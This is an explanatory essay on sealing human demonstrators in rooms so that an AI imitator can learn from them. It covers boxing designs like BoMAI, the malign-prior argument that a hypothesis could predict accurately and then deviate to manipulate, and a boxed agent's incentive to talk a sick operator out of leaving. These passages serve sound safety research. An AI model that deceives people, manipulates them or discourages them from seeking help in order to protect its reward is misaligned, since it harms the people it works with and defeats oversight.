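# Sealed-room episodes: isolating a human demonstrator so that an AI can learn to predict them

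## Why seal a demonstrator off from the world

A sealed-room episode is a way of collecting human behaviour for an AI system to learn to predict and reproduce. A person, called the *demonstrator*, works in a closed room for a fixed period, and as long as the arrangement holds, no information enters or leaves. In the simplest case, the demonstrator types answers to a set of questions for eight hours while a program learns to predict each next word. Sealing the room gives the program less to predict. People at work usually read the news, ring a colleague or ask a chatbot, and a program that predicts their words well has to predict some of the information they get this way too.

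### Imitation as prediction

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a demonstrator does, using a record of the demonstrator's actions. The *imitator* is the AI that acts. It contains a *predictor*, which takes the task input (the question and any accompanying material) and everything typed so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The imitator samples its next word from those probabilities, so if the predictor gives "however" a 30 per cent chance, the imitator writes it about three times in ten. If the probabilities were perfect, the imitator's text would follow the same distribution as the demonstrator's, and a reader could only guess which of them had written a given page.

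The attraction is mostly safety. An AI that pursues a goal may reach it in a way nobody wanted, whereas an AI that copies a careful person should do roughly what that person would do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a paper about a cautious goal-pursuing agent with a human mentor, concedes that an imitation learner should "mostly only act in the way the mentor would", though perhaps without as strong a guarantee as the paper proves for its own agent.

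*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), however, raises the objection that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people it trains on. It offers the alternative of predicting what humans would write under conditions that have not yet occurred. Such a prediction could be better than any human writing in the model's training data, but no better than the best that a conceivable human could write.

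An eight-hour session is also one continuous run, so a bad paragraph written in the morning stays on the page and later paragraphs build on it. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes the learner starts fresh after each attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents what it describes as the first formal results for an imitation learner whose environment does not reset, with error bounds that hold after a finite time, not only in the limit.

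### Candidate programs and their weights

An idealised predictor starts with an enormous list of candidate programs, each of which assigns a probability to every possible next word. One candidate might be a crude table of word frequencies. Another might model the demonstrator's habits of thought in detail, and a third might model the demonstrator together with the morning's newspaper. The predictor gives each candidate a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities.

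The predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each time the demonstrator types a word, the predictor multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the word, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Candidates that assigned the word a higher probability therefore gain weight relative to the others.

The starting weights are a separate choice, and the usual one in this literature is a *simplicity prior*: a candidate's starting weight falls with its length. Mark Xu's 2020 post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the best-known example, the Solomonoff or "universal" prior, as the set of all Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer program) weighted by description length. In the common form each extra bit of length halves the weight. For a program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits, the weight after some typing is then

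$$w(p \mid \text{words so far}) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(p)} \times \prod_{t} p(\text{word}_t \mid \text{earlier words}).$$

Suppose program A is 100 bits shorter than program B. The odds then start at 2^100 to one in favor of A, or about 10^30 to one. If B gives each word the demonstrator types twice the probability that A does, the odds shift toward B by a factor of two with each word. They are even after 100 words and favor B by about a million to one after 120. A competent typist can type that many words in a few minutes, so even a much shorter program soon loses its advantage if it predicts badly.

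Suppose A and B give identical probabilities to every word up to four o'clock. The product of those probabilities is the same for both, so the ratio of their weights is still the ratio of their priors, however many hours of typing the predictor has seen.

No computer can run this procedure over all programs, but it still matters to people who study real systems. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian method built on the universal prior, has regained some visibility because researchers regularly cite it as a possible part of the explanation of modern deep learning. The arguments for sealed rooms rely on conclusions about the ideal predictor, and how far those conclusions apply to a trained neural network is a separate question.

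### What outside actors do to a prediction

An *outside actor* is any person, organisation or AI system outside the room whose behaviour could affect the demonstrator. Let *x* stand for whatever reaches the demonstrator from outside before the next word: a headline, a colleague's remark, a chatbot's reply. The correct probability for that word is an average over the possibilities,

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{past}) \, P(\text{word} \mid \text{past}, x).$$

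The first factor describes the rest of the world, and the second describes the demonstrator. If the demonstrator checks an election result at noon and writes about it, the predictor needs an election forecast. If the demonstrator phones a colleague, the predictor needs some model of the colleague. Bayes' rule gives more weight to candidates that assigned high probability to the demonstrator's words, whether or not they model only the demonstrator. If the demonstrator has contact with the outside world, those will tend to be candidates that model outside actors as well.

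Outside help is a particular problem when it comes from another AI. If the demonstrator pastes in a chatbot's paragraph for one answer in five, a perfect imitator would produce an AI's paragraph about as often, and doing so would improve its score as a predictor. The safety argument for imitation depended on the outputs coming from a careful human, but here some come from a system that may be more capable than the human and may have been built with quite different aims. If that system tends to write text that manipulates its user, an accurate predictor would produce the manipulative text wherever the demonstrator would have passed it on.

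A demonstrator who reads a chatbot's answer before pasting it can catch the mistakes they recognise. This safeguard is weak when the chatbot knows more about the subject than the demonstrator does, which is when people are most inclined to consult it. If the chatbot is the same AI that is learning to predict the demonstrator, the problem also becomes circular, because the AI then has to predict what its own predictions will lead to.

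When the door is closed and there are no leaks, *x* is always "nothing", so the sum has a single term and the predictor can ignore what happens outside the room that day. The demonstrator still remembers what happened before the door closed, including AI-written text they read.

### The worry about malign hypotheses

The list of candidates creates another difficulty. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that the universal prior may be "malign"; the 2024 post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the later discussion back to him. His argument begins with the fact that a short program can do a great deal if it runs long enough. A few simple rules might produce a whole universe with its own physics, and some such universes might contain intelligent beings.

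Suppose these beings work out that someone elsewhere is making decisions with a predictor that weights programs by length, and that their own universe is one of those programs. The predictor treats whatever their universe prints as a prediction. They could have it print the right words for a long time, so that it keeps its weight as an accurate program. Then, when an important decision depends on the next prediction, they could print something else to sway whoever reads it. A *malign hypothesis* is a candidate program like this, whose predictions are accurate for a time and then deliberately wrong in order to influence our world.

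The malign program can compete with a straightforward model of a person typing, despite seeming far more elaborate, because it may be shorter. An honest program that starts from the laws of physics must also include the bits that specify where in the universe to find this particular keyboard. The malign program doesn't need to contain that location, because the beings inside it can work out which predictors are worth influencing and target those. If this saves 40 bits on balance, the malign program starts with about a trillion times the prior probability of the honest one. The two programs make the same predictions until the malign one deviates, so by the arithmetic above, no amount of ordinary typing narrows the gap.

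People still disagree about how likely any of this is, as the posts in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* show, and a former sceptic partly accepted the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Sealing the room does not settle the matter, because it affects the demonstrator but does not remove any program from the predictor's candidates. It might help indirectly. If an accurate model of the demonstrator no longer needs to include the outside world, a predictor could penalise candidates that use computation to model one.

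### Where the sealed room comes from

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum about the universal prior, uses a person in a sealed room to illustrate a prediction that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) listed the post as new on 15 March of that year. In the example, some people build an inductor (a general-purpose predictor), give it a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. A human in a sealed room will generate those next bits after thinking for a year, so the people outside can read a forecast of the human's conclusions without waiting that long.

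The author adds that this "probably isn't the best way to use an inductor" and offers it as a demonstration. It demonstrates the danger well, because the human's real answer arrives a year after the forecast, when the people outside may already have acted on it. A commenter under the post observes that a malign hypothesis loses weight whenever the true behaviour contradicts it, so an attacker would design it to deviate only late. With a year's delay, such a hypothesis could produce a false forecast that people act on before the real answer counts against it.

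The post also describes a case in which sealing the room would not help. Aliens could build real planets that resemble Earth and use nanobots to influence what the human in the box says. An inductor that takes this possibility seriously may conclude that it is probably on one of those planets, and so predict whatever the aliens would have the human write. The author finds this absurd, since predicting a person shouldn't require a theory of aliens, and would like an inductor that keeps to "the local phenomenon of the human in the box". This is the closest the post comes to giving a reason for sealing anyone in. It doesn't specify the room's design, what the human may take inside, or a schedule of episodes.

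The sealed room and its episodes come from a design with another purpose. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, a reinforcement learner, meaning a system that chooses actions so as to collect reward. The standard fear is that a very capable reinforcement learner would seize control of its own reward supply and neutralise anyone who might interfere. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human *operator*, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's rewards, and these are all in before anything it has done can affect the outside world, so power there is of no use to it.

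The 2019 design seals the operator, who gives rewards, in a room to limit the agent's incentives. The agent does not imitate the operator. For simple tasks, an automatic reward-giver could replace the operator, and Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the human is there to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure. An imitation learner needs a human demonstrator even for simple tasks, because the demonstrator's behaviour is what it learns.

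BoMAI does have a second human, a mentor separate from the operator, who chooses the actions during some episodes. The mentor is the nearest thing in the design to a demonstrator, because the agent keeps Bayesian weights over candidate descriptions of the mentor's behaviour, updated by the same multiplication rule as above. It uses those weights to estimate how much it would learn by handing over an episode to the mentor. In the other episodes it pursues reward. The paper proves that, in the limit, BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and predicts that it will do vastly better, whereas a good imitator would perform about as well as its demonstrator.

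Because the purposes differ, different leaks matter. BoMAI's incentive argument depends on the agent's influence staying inside the room until the episode ends. A radio in the room would not undermine that argument, since hearing the news gives the agent no way to affect events outside. The radio would be a problem for a demonstrator, however. A camera that only sends pictures out would do little harm as long as nobody could send a response back in.

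The two purposes overlap in one respect. BoMAI has to predict what the operator will type, and its design favours models in which the outside world stays fixed during an episode. This is meant to keep the agent from planning around outside events, but a predictor of a sealed-in demonstrator could use it too.

Neither the 2017 post nor the 2019 paper gives a complete proposal for sealing in a demonstrator so that an imitator can predict them. Anyone who wants to run such an episode has to combine the person and the predictor from the post with the sealed room and the episode structure from the paper. The theorems about BoMAI do not transfer to this combination, because they concern a reward-maximiser. Someone would have to prove the corresponding results for an imitator separately.

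## Setting up the room and the episode

The BoMAI design includes a room, a door and rules for ending an episode, and most of this can also work for a demonstrator. Some of the rules have to change because the leaks that matter here are leaks into the room.

### The boxed agent's rules

BoMAI's room has one door, which locks when the operator starts an episode. The episode lasts a fixed number of timesteps, each consisting of one message from the agent, one reply from the operator and one reward. Both texts have a maximum length. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and the computer has no outside connection. Its operating system is local and formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

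The operator can stop early by pressing a button, but Cohen and colleagues have the computer complete the episode before the door opens. If the episode has 100 timesteps and the operator presses the button after 60, the agent receives 40 rewards of 0 and 40 empty strings of text in place of replies. The door then unlocks, so nothing that happens outside can raise the episode's total reward. A time limit stops an episode from lasting forever. After an episode, the operator may leave, and the next one begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

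The zeros mean that the agent loses reward if the operator leaves early. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn this quickly, and suggest reinforcing it during episodes led by the human mentor, who always takes over for a whole episode. But if an operator feels ill and asks the agent whether to see a doctor, the agent has an incentive to say no, because it loses reward if the operator leaves. An imitator has no such incentive because it collects no reward.

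An appendix to the 2019 paper describes the physical room. The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box inside a second concrete box, with a near-vacuum between each pair of layers and a Faraday cage (a conducting shell that blocks radio waves) around the outside. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup, including the operator. According to the paper, the risk to the operator is well below a coal miner's. The explosives are there in case a very capable agent uses the operator to get a message out. A demonstrator's room has no such agent, so it doesn't need them.

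### The causal diagram

The paper also draws these rules as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly influences the second. The items include the agent's actions, the rewards, the state of the room and the state of the outside world. During an episode, an action can influence the room and, through it, the rewards, but no path runs from an action out to the world and back to a reward. The operator can leave and return between episodes, so the state of the room on Monday can influence the world, which can then influence the state of the room on Tuesday. If the agent talks the operator into founding a company on Monday evening, the company might well affect Tuesday's rewards but can't affect Monday's.

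Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent may not be as safe as the diagram of its setup suggests. The agent might hypothesise that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed, and someone could alter the stored number after the door opens. They address this with a prior that penalises memory use. A demonstrator's record has a similar weakness, since the predictor learns from a file and not from the typing itself. If an editor later tidies the file, or runs it through an AI spelling corrector, an outside actor has influenced the data, however well the room was sealed. The file therefore needs to be closed to edits before the door opens.

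### Turning the operator into a demonstrator

In the converted episode, one demonstrator replaces BoMAI's two humans. The demonstrator sits in the room, like the operator, and, like the mentor, supplies behaviour for the AI to learn.

| | BoMAI's episode | Demonstrator's episode |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen | The agent's action | The task input |
| What the human types | A reply and a reward | An answer, which becomes the training data |
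| AI in the room | The agent | None |
| Main direction to block | Out of the room | Into the room |
| After an early exit | Zeros and empty replies fill the remaining timesteps | The record stops |

For episode *i*, with task input *x* and typed words *a*, the predictor learns

$$P(a_{i,j} \mid x_i,\; a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,j-1},\; \text{earlier episodes}).$$

The model conditions on the task input, so training scores only the demonstrator's words. It also conditions on the earlier episodes, because the demonstrator remembers them. The episodes therefore form the kind of continuous history that *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* deals with.

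Removing BoMAI's reward is not enough to make it an imitator. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant with no reward. Each episode ends with a description of a hypothetical event, and the operator types the probability that it will happen. The agent chooses its words to make those probabilities as accurate as possible. It still needs the sealed room, because otherwise it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. An imitator doesn't choose words for their effect on anyone, so its room can have looser restrictions on what gets out.

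Information entering the room needs more attention than the 2019 paper gives it. The appendix argues that nobody outside can learn what the operator is doing, but it makes no similar argument about what the operator can learn from outside. Thick walls limit both, but a pressure sensor won't reveal that the demonstrator can hear a television next door. Someone should also check the computer for software that responds to the demonstrator. Autocomplete built on a language model counts as an AI in the room, even if it only finishes sentences.

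### When the demonstrator leaves early

Copying BoMAI's early-exit rule would spoil the data. The empty strings that follow the button press do no harm to an agent that learns from rewards, but an imitator would learn them as part of the demonstrator's behaviour and produce blank text for the last three hours of the day. The record should end at the last thing the demonstrator typed.

The project should keep unfinished episodes, because the refusals in them may be the most valuable part of the record. Suppose that in 100 episodes a demonstrator faces a hard question about closing a hospital ward, and in 20 of them gives up and walks out. An imitator trained on only the 80 finished answers will always produce a recommendation, although the person it imitates refuses one time in five.

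How to record an exit also depends on why the demonstrator left. A demonstrator who gives up on the question is showing how they behave, so the imitator should learn to stop at the same kind of point. The recorder can treat this exit as one more action, with a special marker that nobody can type by accident. BoMAI similarly uses a null observation, which the operator can't enter, to represent a candidate program that has stopped producing output. If the demonstrator left because of a fire alarm, the cause came from outside the room, so the record should end just before the alarm and training should not score the predictor on the ending.

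In both cases the recorder closes the file before opening the door, as in BoMAI. In an emergency, those two steps have to take well under a second.

### How long, and how many people

In BoMAI, episode length limits how far ahead the agent plans. For an imitator, it sets the longest stretch of unbroken work in the training data. If every training episode lasts one hour, the data contains no example of the demonstrator noticing in hour six that the plan from hour two was wrong.

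A person who works 2,000 hours a year could complete 2,000 one-hour episodes or 250 eight-hour ones. Short episodes cover more tasks, and the room can be much simpler because a person can go an hour without food or a bathroom. But the door opens more often, and each time the demonstrator can bring in fresh memories of the outside (the entry state). A year in the room, as in MIRI's 2017 example, has one opening and leaves time for serious research. But it yields only one example of how the demonstrator starts a task, and it is hard to provide twelve months of food, medical care and company without other people coming in. A day seems the sensible length to start with, because it allows time for drafting and revision and ends before the demonstrator has to sleep.

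Each episode should end at a time fixed in advance. If a supervisor opens the door whenever the answer looks finished, the supervisor's judgement becomes part of what the predictor has to learn.

One person is simpler to predict than several, but a room with a group in it can still be sealed, because colleagues inside the room are part of the system that the predictor is meant to model. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper similarly puts two AI debaters and a human judge in one sealed room, and both debaters lose if the door opens early. Two demonstrators can catch each other's errors and argue about a difficult point, but their conversation has to be recorded. The simplest way to do this is to have them talk by typing. If they settle a question aloud and type only the conclusion, the record will lack the argument that led to it.

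One person is better for a first attempt, mainly because the exit rules are easier. With two people, somebody has to decide whether the episode continues when one leaves.

### Books, clocks and questions

A room with no reference books isolates the demonstrator most completely, but it also leads to answers full of half-remembered figures. A fixed offline library therefore seems worth having. Because it doesn't change during the episode, the predictor can have a complete copy and doesn't need to model anyone who might write new pages. The recorder should log every page the demonstrator opens. Otherwise, if the demonstrator looks up a precise population figure, the predictor has to treat it as something the demonstrator knew by heart. The library should also stay the same from one episode to the next, because anyone who picks books to suit the question is helping to answer it.

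A clock is harmless if someone sets it before the episode and it has no receiver, because its later readings are already fixed. A very cautious project would remove radio-controlled clocks, which do have a receiver. A counter that starts from zero is better, since the imitator can have the same counter when it is in use. If the demonstrator uses the counter to decide to start writing the conclusion in hour seven, an imitator without one would have to guess when to start. Hiding the date achieves little, because the demonstrator already knows it when they enter the room. In a year-long episode, a calendar would let them guess that an election has taken place without revealing who won.

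Task inputs are harder, because they are the one thing that has to come from outside. BoMAI leaves the question to the operator. Demonstrators could also choose their own, but people choose questions they like, and the imitator will have to deal with other people's. A supervisor could pick one each morning, but the choice might reflect the news. If a bank fails overnight, for example, the supervisor might pick a question about banking. The demonstrator probably saw the same headlines before coming in, so a good predictor would use the choice of question as a clue to what happened overnight, and its prediction would again depend on outside events.

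Drawing at random from a pool that was closed weeks earlier avoids this. The pool should still resemble the work the imitator will do, because otherwise the record will be useless even if it is clean. If the imitator will review contracts, the pool should consist of contracts, including some bad ones.

### What the demonstrator knows about the data

The demonstrator has to know that a machine will learn to write as they do. Someone who doesn't know might write more naturally, but they haven't agreed to it, and over 250 episodes they are likely to find out and change how they write. Knowing also makes demonstrators take more care, as people do when they expect an audience, and that is mostly welcome for this purpose.

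The demonstrator should see the same wording every day. If the project tells them which answers it will act on and which it will use only for training, they may put less effort into the training answers. The imitator would then learn to do the same whenever its input contained a hint about which kind of answer was needed. It is safer to make every answer one that someone might act on, and to tell the demonstrator so.

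An imitator trained on people who know about the project may produce text in which the writer wonders whether they are the person or the copy. Michael Cohen, BoMAI's lead designer, accepted in 2019 that if unusual inputs would make real people suspect they were running on a computer, an accurate imitation would suspect it too. He thought this was a minor worry compared with the usual fears about AI, provided the people were already well adjusted. The practical response is to let demonstrators write about the question if it comes up, so that the record contains a calm answer to it.

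### Households instead of rooms

In 2019, Cohen imagined training data that came from households instead of a sealed room. The people in each household would do tasks together and take turns at the computer, so that everybody got time off. If there were several households, each would have a number, which the system would put in front of every input that household received. All the records would go into one long history. To have the AI answer as household 2 would, a user would put a 2 in front of the question. Because the number identifies the household and not the person at the keyboard, the imitation would change character about as often as the real people swapped places.

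This keeps people rested, lets them collaborate, and allows the work to continue around the clock. The numbering also lets the predictor learn from everybody's data while imitating only one group, so a sealed-room project should adopt it.

But Cohen's description has no locked door or fixed episode. Anyone off duty can go shopping, read the news and ask a chatbot about the problem on the screen, then use what they learned on their next shift. Each change of shift can therefore bring in outside information that isn't recorded. Cohen was also willing to give the household a second computer running a predictor trained on other data, to make up for the limits of human knowledge. That might be a good trade for someone who wants capable output, but it gives up the isolation that is the sealed room's main purpose.

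Sealing the whole household for a week and keeping the turn-taking is probably the best way to get round-the-clock work from a closed room. Whether sealing is worth the extra trouble depends partly on how dangerous imitation is without it. Cohen has since argued, with Hutter, that such imitation is not very dangerous. Their 2025 paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could threaten extinction, including Christiano's about malign hypotheses, and explains why they think each is wrong. If they are right, sealing the demonstrator in mainly serves to keep news and other AIs' text out of the data.

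### One eight-hour episode in full

Here is one way of putting the choices together, with a single demonstrator and illustrative numbers.

1. **Four weeks before.** Two people who won't meet the demonstrator write 300 task inputs of the kind the imitator will handle. One asks for a recommendation to a small town that can either repair its reservoir or buy water from a neighbour, and comes with 30 pages of figures. The writers use no AI. A supervisor then closes the pool.

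2. **The day before.** A technician loads the pool, an offline encyclopaedia and a dictionary onto a computer with no network hardware, and checks that it has no language model on it. The demonstrator reads and signs the standard statement about how the project will use the data.

3. **8:30.** The demonstrator leaves phone, watch and papers in a locker, then writes a short note listing the news and any AI-written text they remember from the past day. The supervisor files the note with the episode.

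4. **9:00.** The demonstrator enters a windowless room that has food, water and a bathroom, and closes the door. The counter starts at zero. Only now does the computer draw a task at random, so nobody outside knows which one it is.

5. **9:00 to 17:00.** The demonstrator works on that task alone. There is no pen or paper, and all notes go into the computer. The recorder saves every keystroke, including deletions, and every library page the demonstrator opens, with the counter's reading beside each. Breaks are at the demonstrator's discretion and appear in the record as gaps.

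6. **If the demonstrator wants to leave.** A button beside the door works at any moment. It makes the recorder add the exit marker and close the file, and then it releases the door. The demonstrator gets a full day's pay regardless, since otherwise the record would show how much they need the money.

7. **17:00.** The recorder closes the file, finished or not, and copies it to two write-once discs. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and shows it on the screen. Then the door unlocks.

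8. **17:05.** The demonstrator copies the hash onto a card and signs it. In a short interview the supervisor asks whether anything reached them from outside and, after an early exit, why they left. If the cause was an outside event, the supervisor logs the time, and training stops there. The interview stays out of the training data.

9. **The following week.** The demonstrator can withdraw the whole record but can't edit it, because an edit made at home would be work done outside the room. The project counts withdrawals, for the same reason that it keeps unfinished episodes.

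10. **Release.** A second person computes the hash again from one of the discs and compares it with the signed card. If they match, the file goes to the training machine with the demonstrator's number, the task input and a copy of the library attached.

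## What sealing removes from the prediction problem, and what it leaves

A sealed room gives one guarantee, and it concerns the demonstrator, not the machine that learns from them. Let *S* be the entry state, meaning everything in the room when the door closes, including the demonstrator's memories and plans. Let *X* be the task input, *A* the demonstrator's actions during the episode, and *W* everything that happens outside while the door is closed. If nothing leaks in, then

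$$P(A \mid S, X, W) = P(A \mid S, X).$$

*A* is conditionally independent of *W* given *S* and *X*, so somebody who knew *S* and *X* completely would learn nothing more about the day's typing from the day's newspapers.

Without that condition, the two can still be related. Suppose a demonstrator goes in worried about a bank and writes about it all morning, and the bank fails at noon. Anyone reading along could have predicted the noon news better than chance. The state of the bank at nine o'clock affected both the writing and the news, even though the news didn't affect the writing.

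The equation also requires a task input that doesn't depend on *W*, which is one reason to draw the input from a pool closed weeks earlier. The equation can still fail after the door opens if outside events affect which records the project keeps. Suppose 30 demonstrators in 100 write that the bank will fail and 70 write that it won't. The bank fails that afternoon, and half of the 70 withdraw their files out of embarrassment. Of the 65 files left, 46 per cent contain the correct forecast. An imitator trained on them would seem to have foreseen the failure more often than the demonstrators did. Demonstrators should keep the right to withdraw, but the project can ask them to decide before the door opens and can count any later withdrawals separately.

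### The entry state

The predictor never sees *S*. It has the task input and the records of earlier episodes, *H*, so it has to average over the entry states that might lie behind them:

$$P(A \mid X, H) = \sum_s P(s \mid X, H)\, P(A \mid s, X).$$

The factor on the right describes what a person in a given state does in a closed room. The other factor describes how they came to be in that state, which depends on what they read at breakfast, whom they argued with last week and which chatbot they used the night before. Because of this second factor, the prediction still depends on the outside world.

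It comes back only once, though, and the predictor can learn about it during the day by using Bayes' rule to reweight the possible entry states after each word, just as it reweights candidate programs.

If the demonstrator mentions at 9:20 that their sister works for the water company, the predictor can use that for the rest of the day. In an open office, the sister might call at two with new information.

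*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about imitation learning in environments that never reset, points out that an imitator only has to be bigger than the demonstrator, so it avoids the puzzle of a machine modelling a world that contains itself. A predictor of that size is enough for one episode with a known entry state. Over many episodes, a correct description of the demonstrator also has to cover how their entry state changes, which involves the world they return to between episodes.

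The post adds that modelling the whole world wouldn't be a big theoretical problem either. As long as the walls of the computer hold, a model of everything outside the computer is as accurate as a model of everything. Such a model doesn't have to contain the computer, which removes the logical difficulty. But the world is still much larger than one person, so a predictor would save a lot of work if it could avoid modelling most of it.

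### The weather after eight hours

A toy example shows how much outside information the closed door blocks. The weather outside is wet or dry with equal probability, and each hour it flips with probability 0.1. The demonstrator sees the weather as the door closes at nine. At five, the demonstrator's task is to say what the weather is now.

With a window, the demonstrator looks out and answers correctly, so the answer carries one bit of information about the five o'clock weather, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Without a window, the best they can do is report what they saw at nine.

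Let *m*ₙ be the probability that the weather after *n* hours matches the weather at nine. There is a match an hour later if it matched before and didn't flip, or didn't match and did flip:

$$m_{n+1} = 0.9\,m_n + 0.1\,(1 - m_n) = 0.1 + 0.8\,m_n.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *m*ₙ₊₁ − ½ = 0.8 (*m*ₙ − ½), so the advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a fifth every hour. Since *m*₀ = 1,

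$$m_8 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^8 \approx 0.5 + 0.084 = 0.584.$$

The information left is one bit minus the remaining uncertainty about the five o'clock weather:

$$1 + 0.584 \log_2 0.584 + 0.416 \log_2 0.416 \approx 1 - 0.453 - 0.526 \approx 0.02 \text{ bits}.$$

So the sealed answer carries about a fiftieth as much information about the current weather as the answer from someone with a window.

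This doesn't make the five o'clock answer easier to predict, because a predictor that doesn't know whether it was raining at nine still lacks one bit of information about what the demonstrator will say. Sealing helps when the demonstrator is asked about the weather repeatedly. Suppose the task asks for the current weather every hour from ten to five. With a window, the first answer contains one bit and each of the other seven adds 0.47 bits, because the weather may have changed, for a total of about 4.3 bits. In the sealed room, a demonstrator who sticks to what they saw gives the same answer eight times, for a total of one bit. If the predictor also has a note of the nine o'clock weather, the sealed-room answers add no information, while the answers from the room with the window still add about 3.8 bits.

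The example also depends on the weather changing quickly. A slower-changing fact, such as whether most people in town trust a particular chatbot, might flip with probability 0.001 an hour, or about once in six weeks.

| Time since the door closed | Weather: chance of a match | Weather: bits left | Slow fact: chance of a match | Slow fact: bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.900 | 0.53 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
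| 8 hours | 0.584 | 0.02 | 0.992 | 0.93 |
| 24 hours | 0.502 | under 0.0001 | 0.977 | 0.84 |
| 1 week | 0.500 | under 0.0001 | 0.857 | 0.41 |

An eight-hour episode removes nearly all the current information about the weather, but only seven per cent of the current information about the slowly changing fact. Breaking news is like the weather in this respect. The influence of AI systems on how people write and think is probably much more like the slowly changing fact, so a day in a sealed room removes little of it.

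### Memories and habits

The most obvious thing a demonstrator can bring into the room is a memorised text. If they knew they would be asked about the town's reservoir, they could have a chatbot write the recommendation on Sunday, memorise it, and type it out in the room on Monday. Drawing the task at random after the door closes mostly prevents this, because 300 possible tasks are too many to prepare for.

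Habits are harder to deal with. Someone who has used chatbots every day for three years may have picked up their phrasing, their way of laying out an answer, and some of their opinions. The note the demonstrator writes before going in covers the past day's reading, so it misses these habits. A project could recruit people who rarely use AI, but they may not be typical of the profession it wants to imitate. It could also ask demonstrators to avoid AI for a week beforehand. They would forget particular answers, but probably not how they had learned to write a summary.

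Someone might also influence the demonstrator deliberately. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses removing all AI-written text from a model's training data, and raises the objection, which may be fatal, that a malign superintelligence could manipulate humans into writing what it wants. A sealed room makes this harder. The AI would have to influence the demonstrator before nine o'clock without knowing the question, and the effect would have to last through eight hours of the demonstrator thinking alone. That should defeat most attempts to plant a particular answer. An attempt to make people more trusting of a company's products could still succeed, because that trust would affect their answers to many questions.

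The project could give the note to the predictor along with the task. The predictor could then estimate *S* more accurately, and a user could ask for a demonstrator whose note lists no AI-written text. The user would get a person who writes such a note, whether or not the note is accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains that a user can condition a predictor on observations, such as what a camera shows, but not directly on the facts behind them. If a third of the people with clean notes have forgotten something a chatbot told them yesterday, an accurate imitator will behave like one of them in about a third of its runs.

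### Task inputs from outside

The task input is on the same side of the equation as the entry state, so the guarantee does not limit how much it can influence the demonstrator. If a consultant used a chatbot to prepare the 30 pages of reservoir figures, the demonstrator will spend the morning reading AI-written text.

Still, this is a smaller problem for the predictor than a chatbot in the room would be. If the demonstrator consults a chatbot during an episode, the predictor has to predict what the chatbot will say. The predictor already has the text in the task input, so it only has to predict how the demonstrator responds to it. The remaining worry is that a misleading argument in the input may persuade the demonstrator, and an accurate imitator will act persuaded about as often.

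The project can screen its training data for AI-written text by choosing writers who don't use AI, closing the pool early and having somebody check each item. But once the imitator is in use, its inputs will come from customers, many of whom will have written them with an AI's help. Perfectly screened training data would contain no record of how the demonstrator reacts to a slick, misleading document. A pool that includes some AI-written documents, a few of them misleading, would be better preparation. The supervisor should label these documents in the project's own files, but leave the label off the demonstrator's screen if customers' documents won't have one.

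Inputs can also reveal the date. In training, tasks are drawn at random, so the task is unrelated to the demonstrator's state that morning. In use, a contract signed in 2029 suggests that its reader lives in 2029 or later. An accurate predictor may then put more weight on entry states from that time and try to predict a demonstrator who has had three more years of contact with AI systems. Removing the dates helps a little, but a contract usually contains many other clues to when it was written, and some of them affect the answer.

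### Change between episodes

A demonstrator who enters the room in 2026 has lived among AI systems for several years. Someone doing the same work in 2016 would have had quite different habits, and someone in 2030 may be different again. Sealing the room can't remove these differences, because they develop before the demonstrator enters.

A change in the demonstrator need not spoil the records, since the demonstrator is still the person the project set out to imitate. But a good predictor will also learn the trend. If each month's answers resemble a chatbot's a little more than the previous month's, the best prediction for an episode a year after the final record is an answer that resembles a chatbot's more than any answer in the data does.

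The imitator itself can also contribute to the trend. Demonstrators may read its output at home, and what they read becomes part of their next entry state. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a general form of this problem, which it calls self-fulfilling prophecies. In its example, a model forecasts a fall in share prices, so people sell and prices fall. A predictor that takes its own effects into account can be more accurate if it chooses forecasts that bring themselves about. This can't happen during an episode, because the demonstrator sees no forecast, but it can happen slowly between episodes. The project can forbid demonstrators to read the imitator's output while the project is still collecting records, but the rule gets hard to keep if the imitator becomes popular.

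Dating each episode deals with much of the drift. The recorder puts the true date at the start of every episode, and a user who wants the demonstrator as they were on 14 March 2026 puts that date before the task. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends much the same for ordinary text, with a date and a web address attached to each document, and says the labels in the training data should always be genuine. Using a false date later should be acceptable if training never contained one, because the model should then have learned to predict the process that produced its training data. A sealed-room project can easily keep its training dates genuine because it controls the clock.

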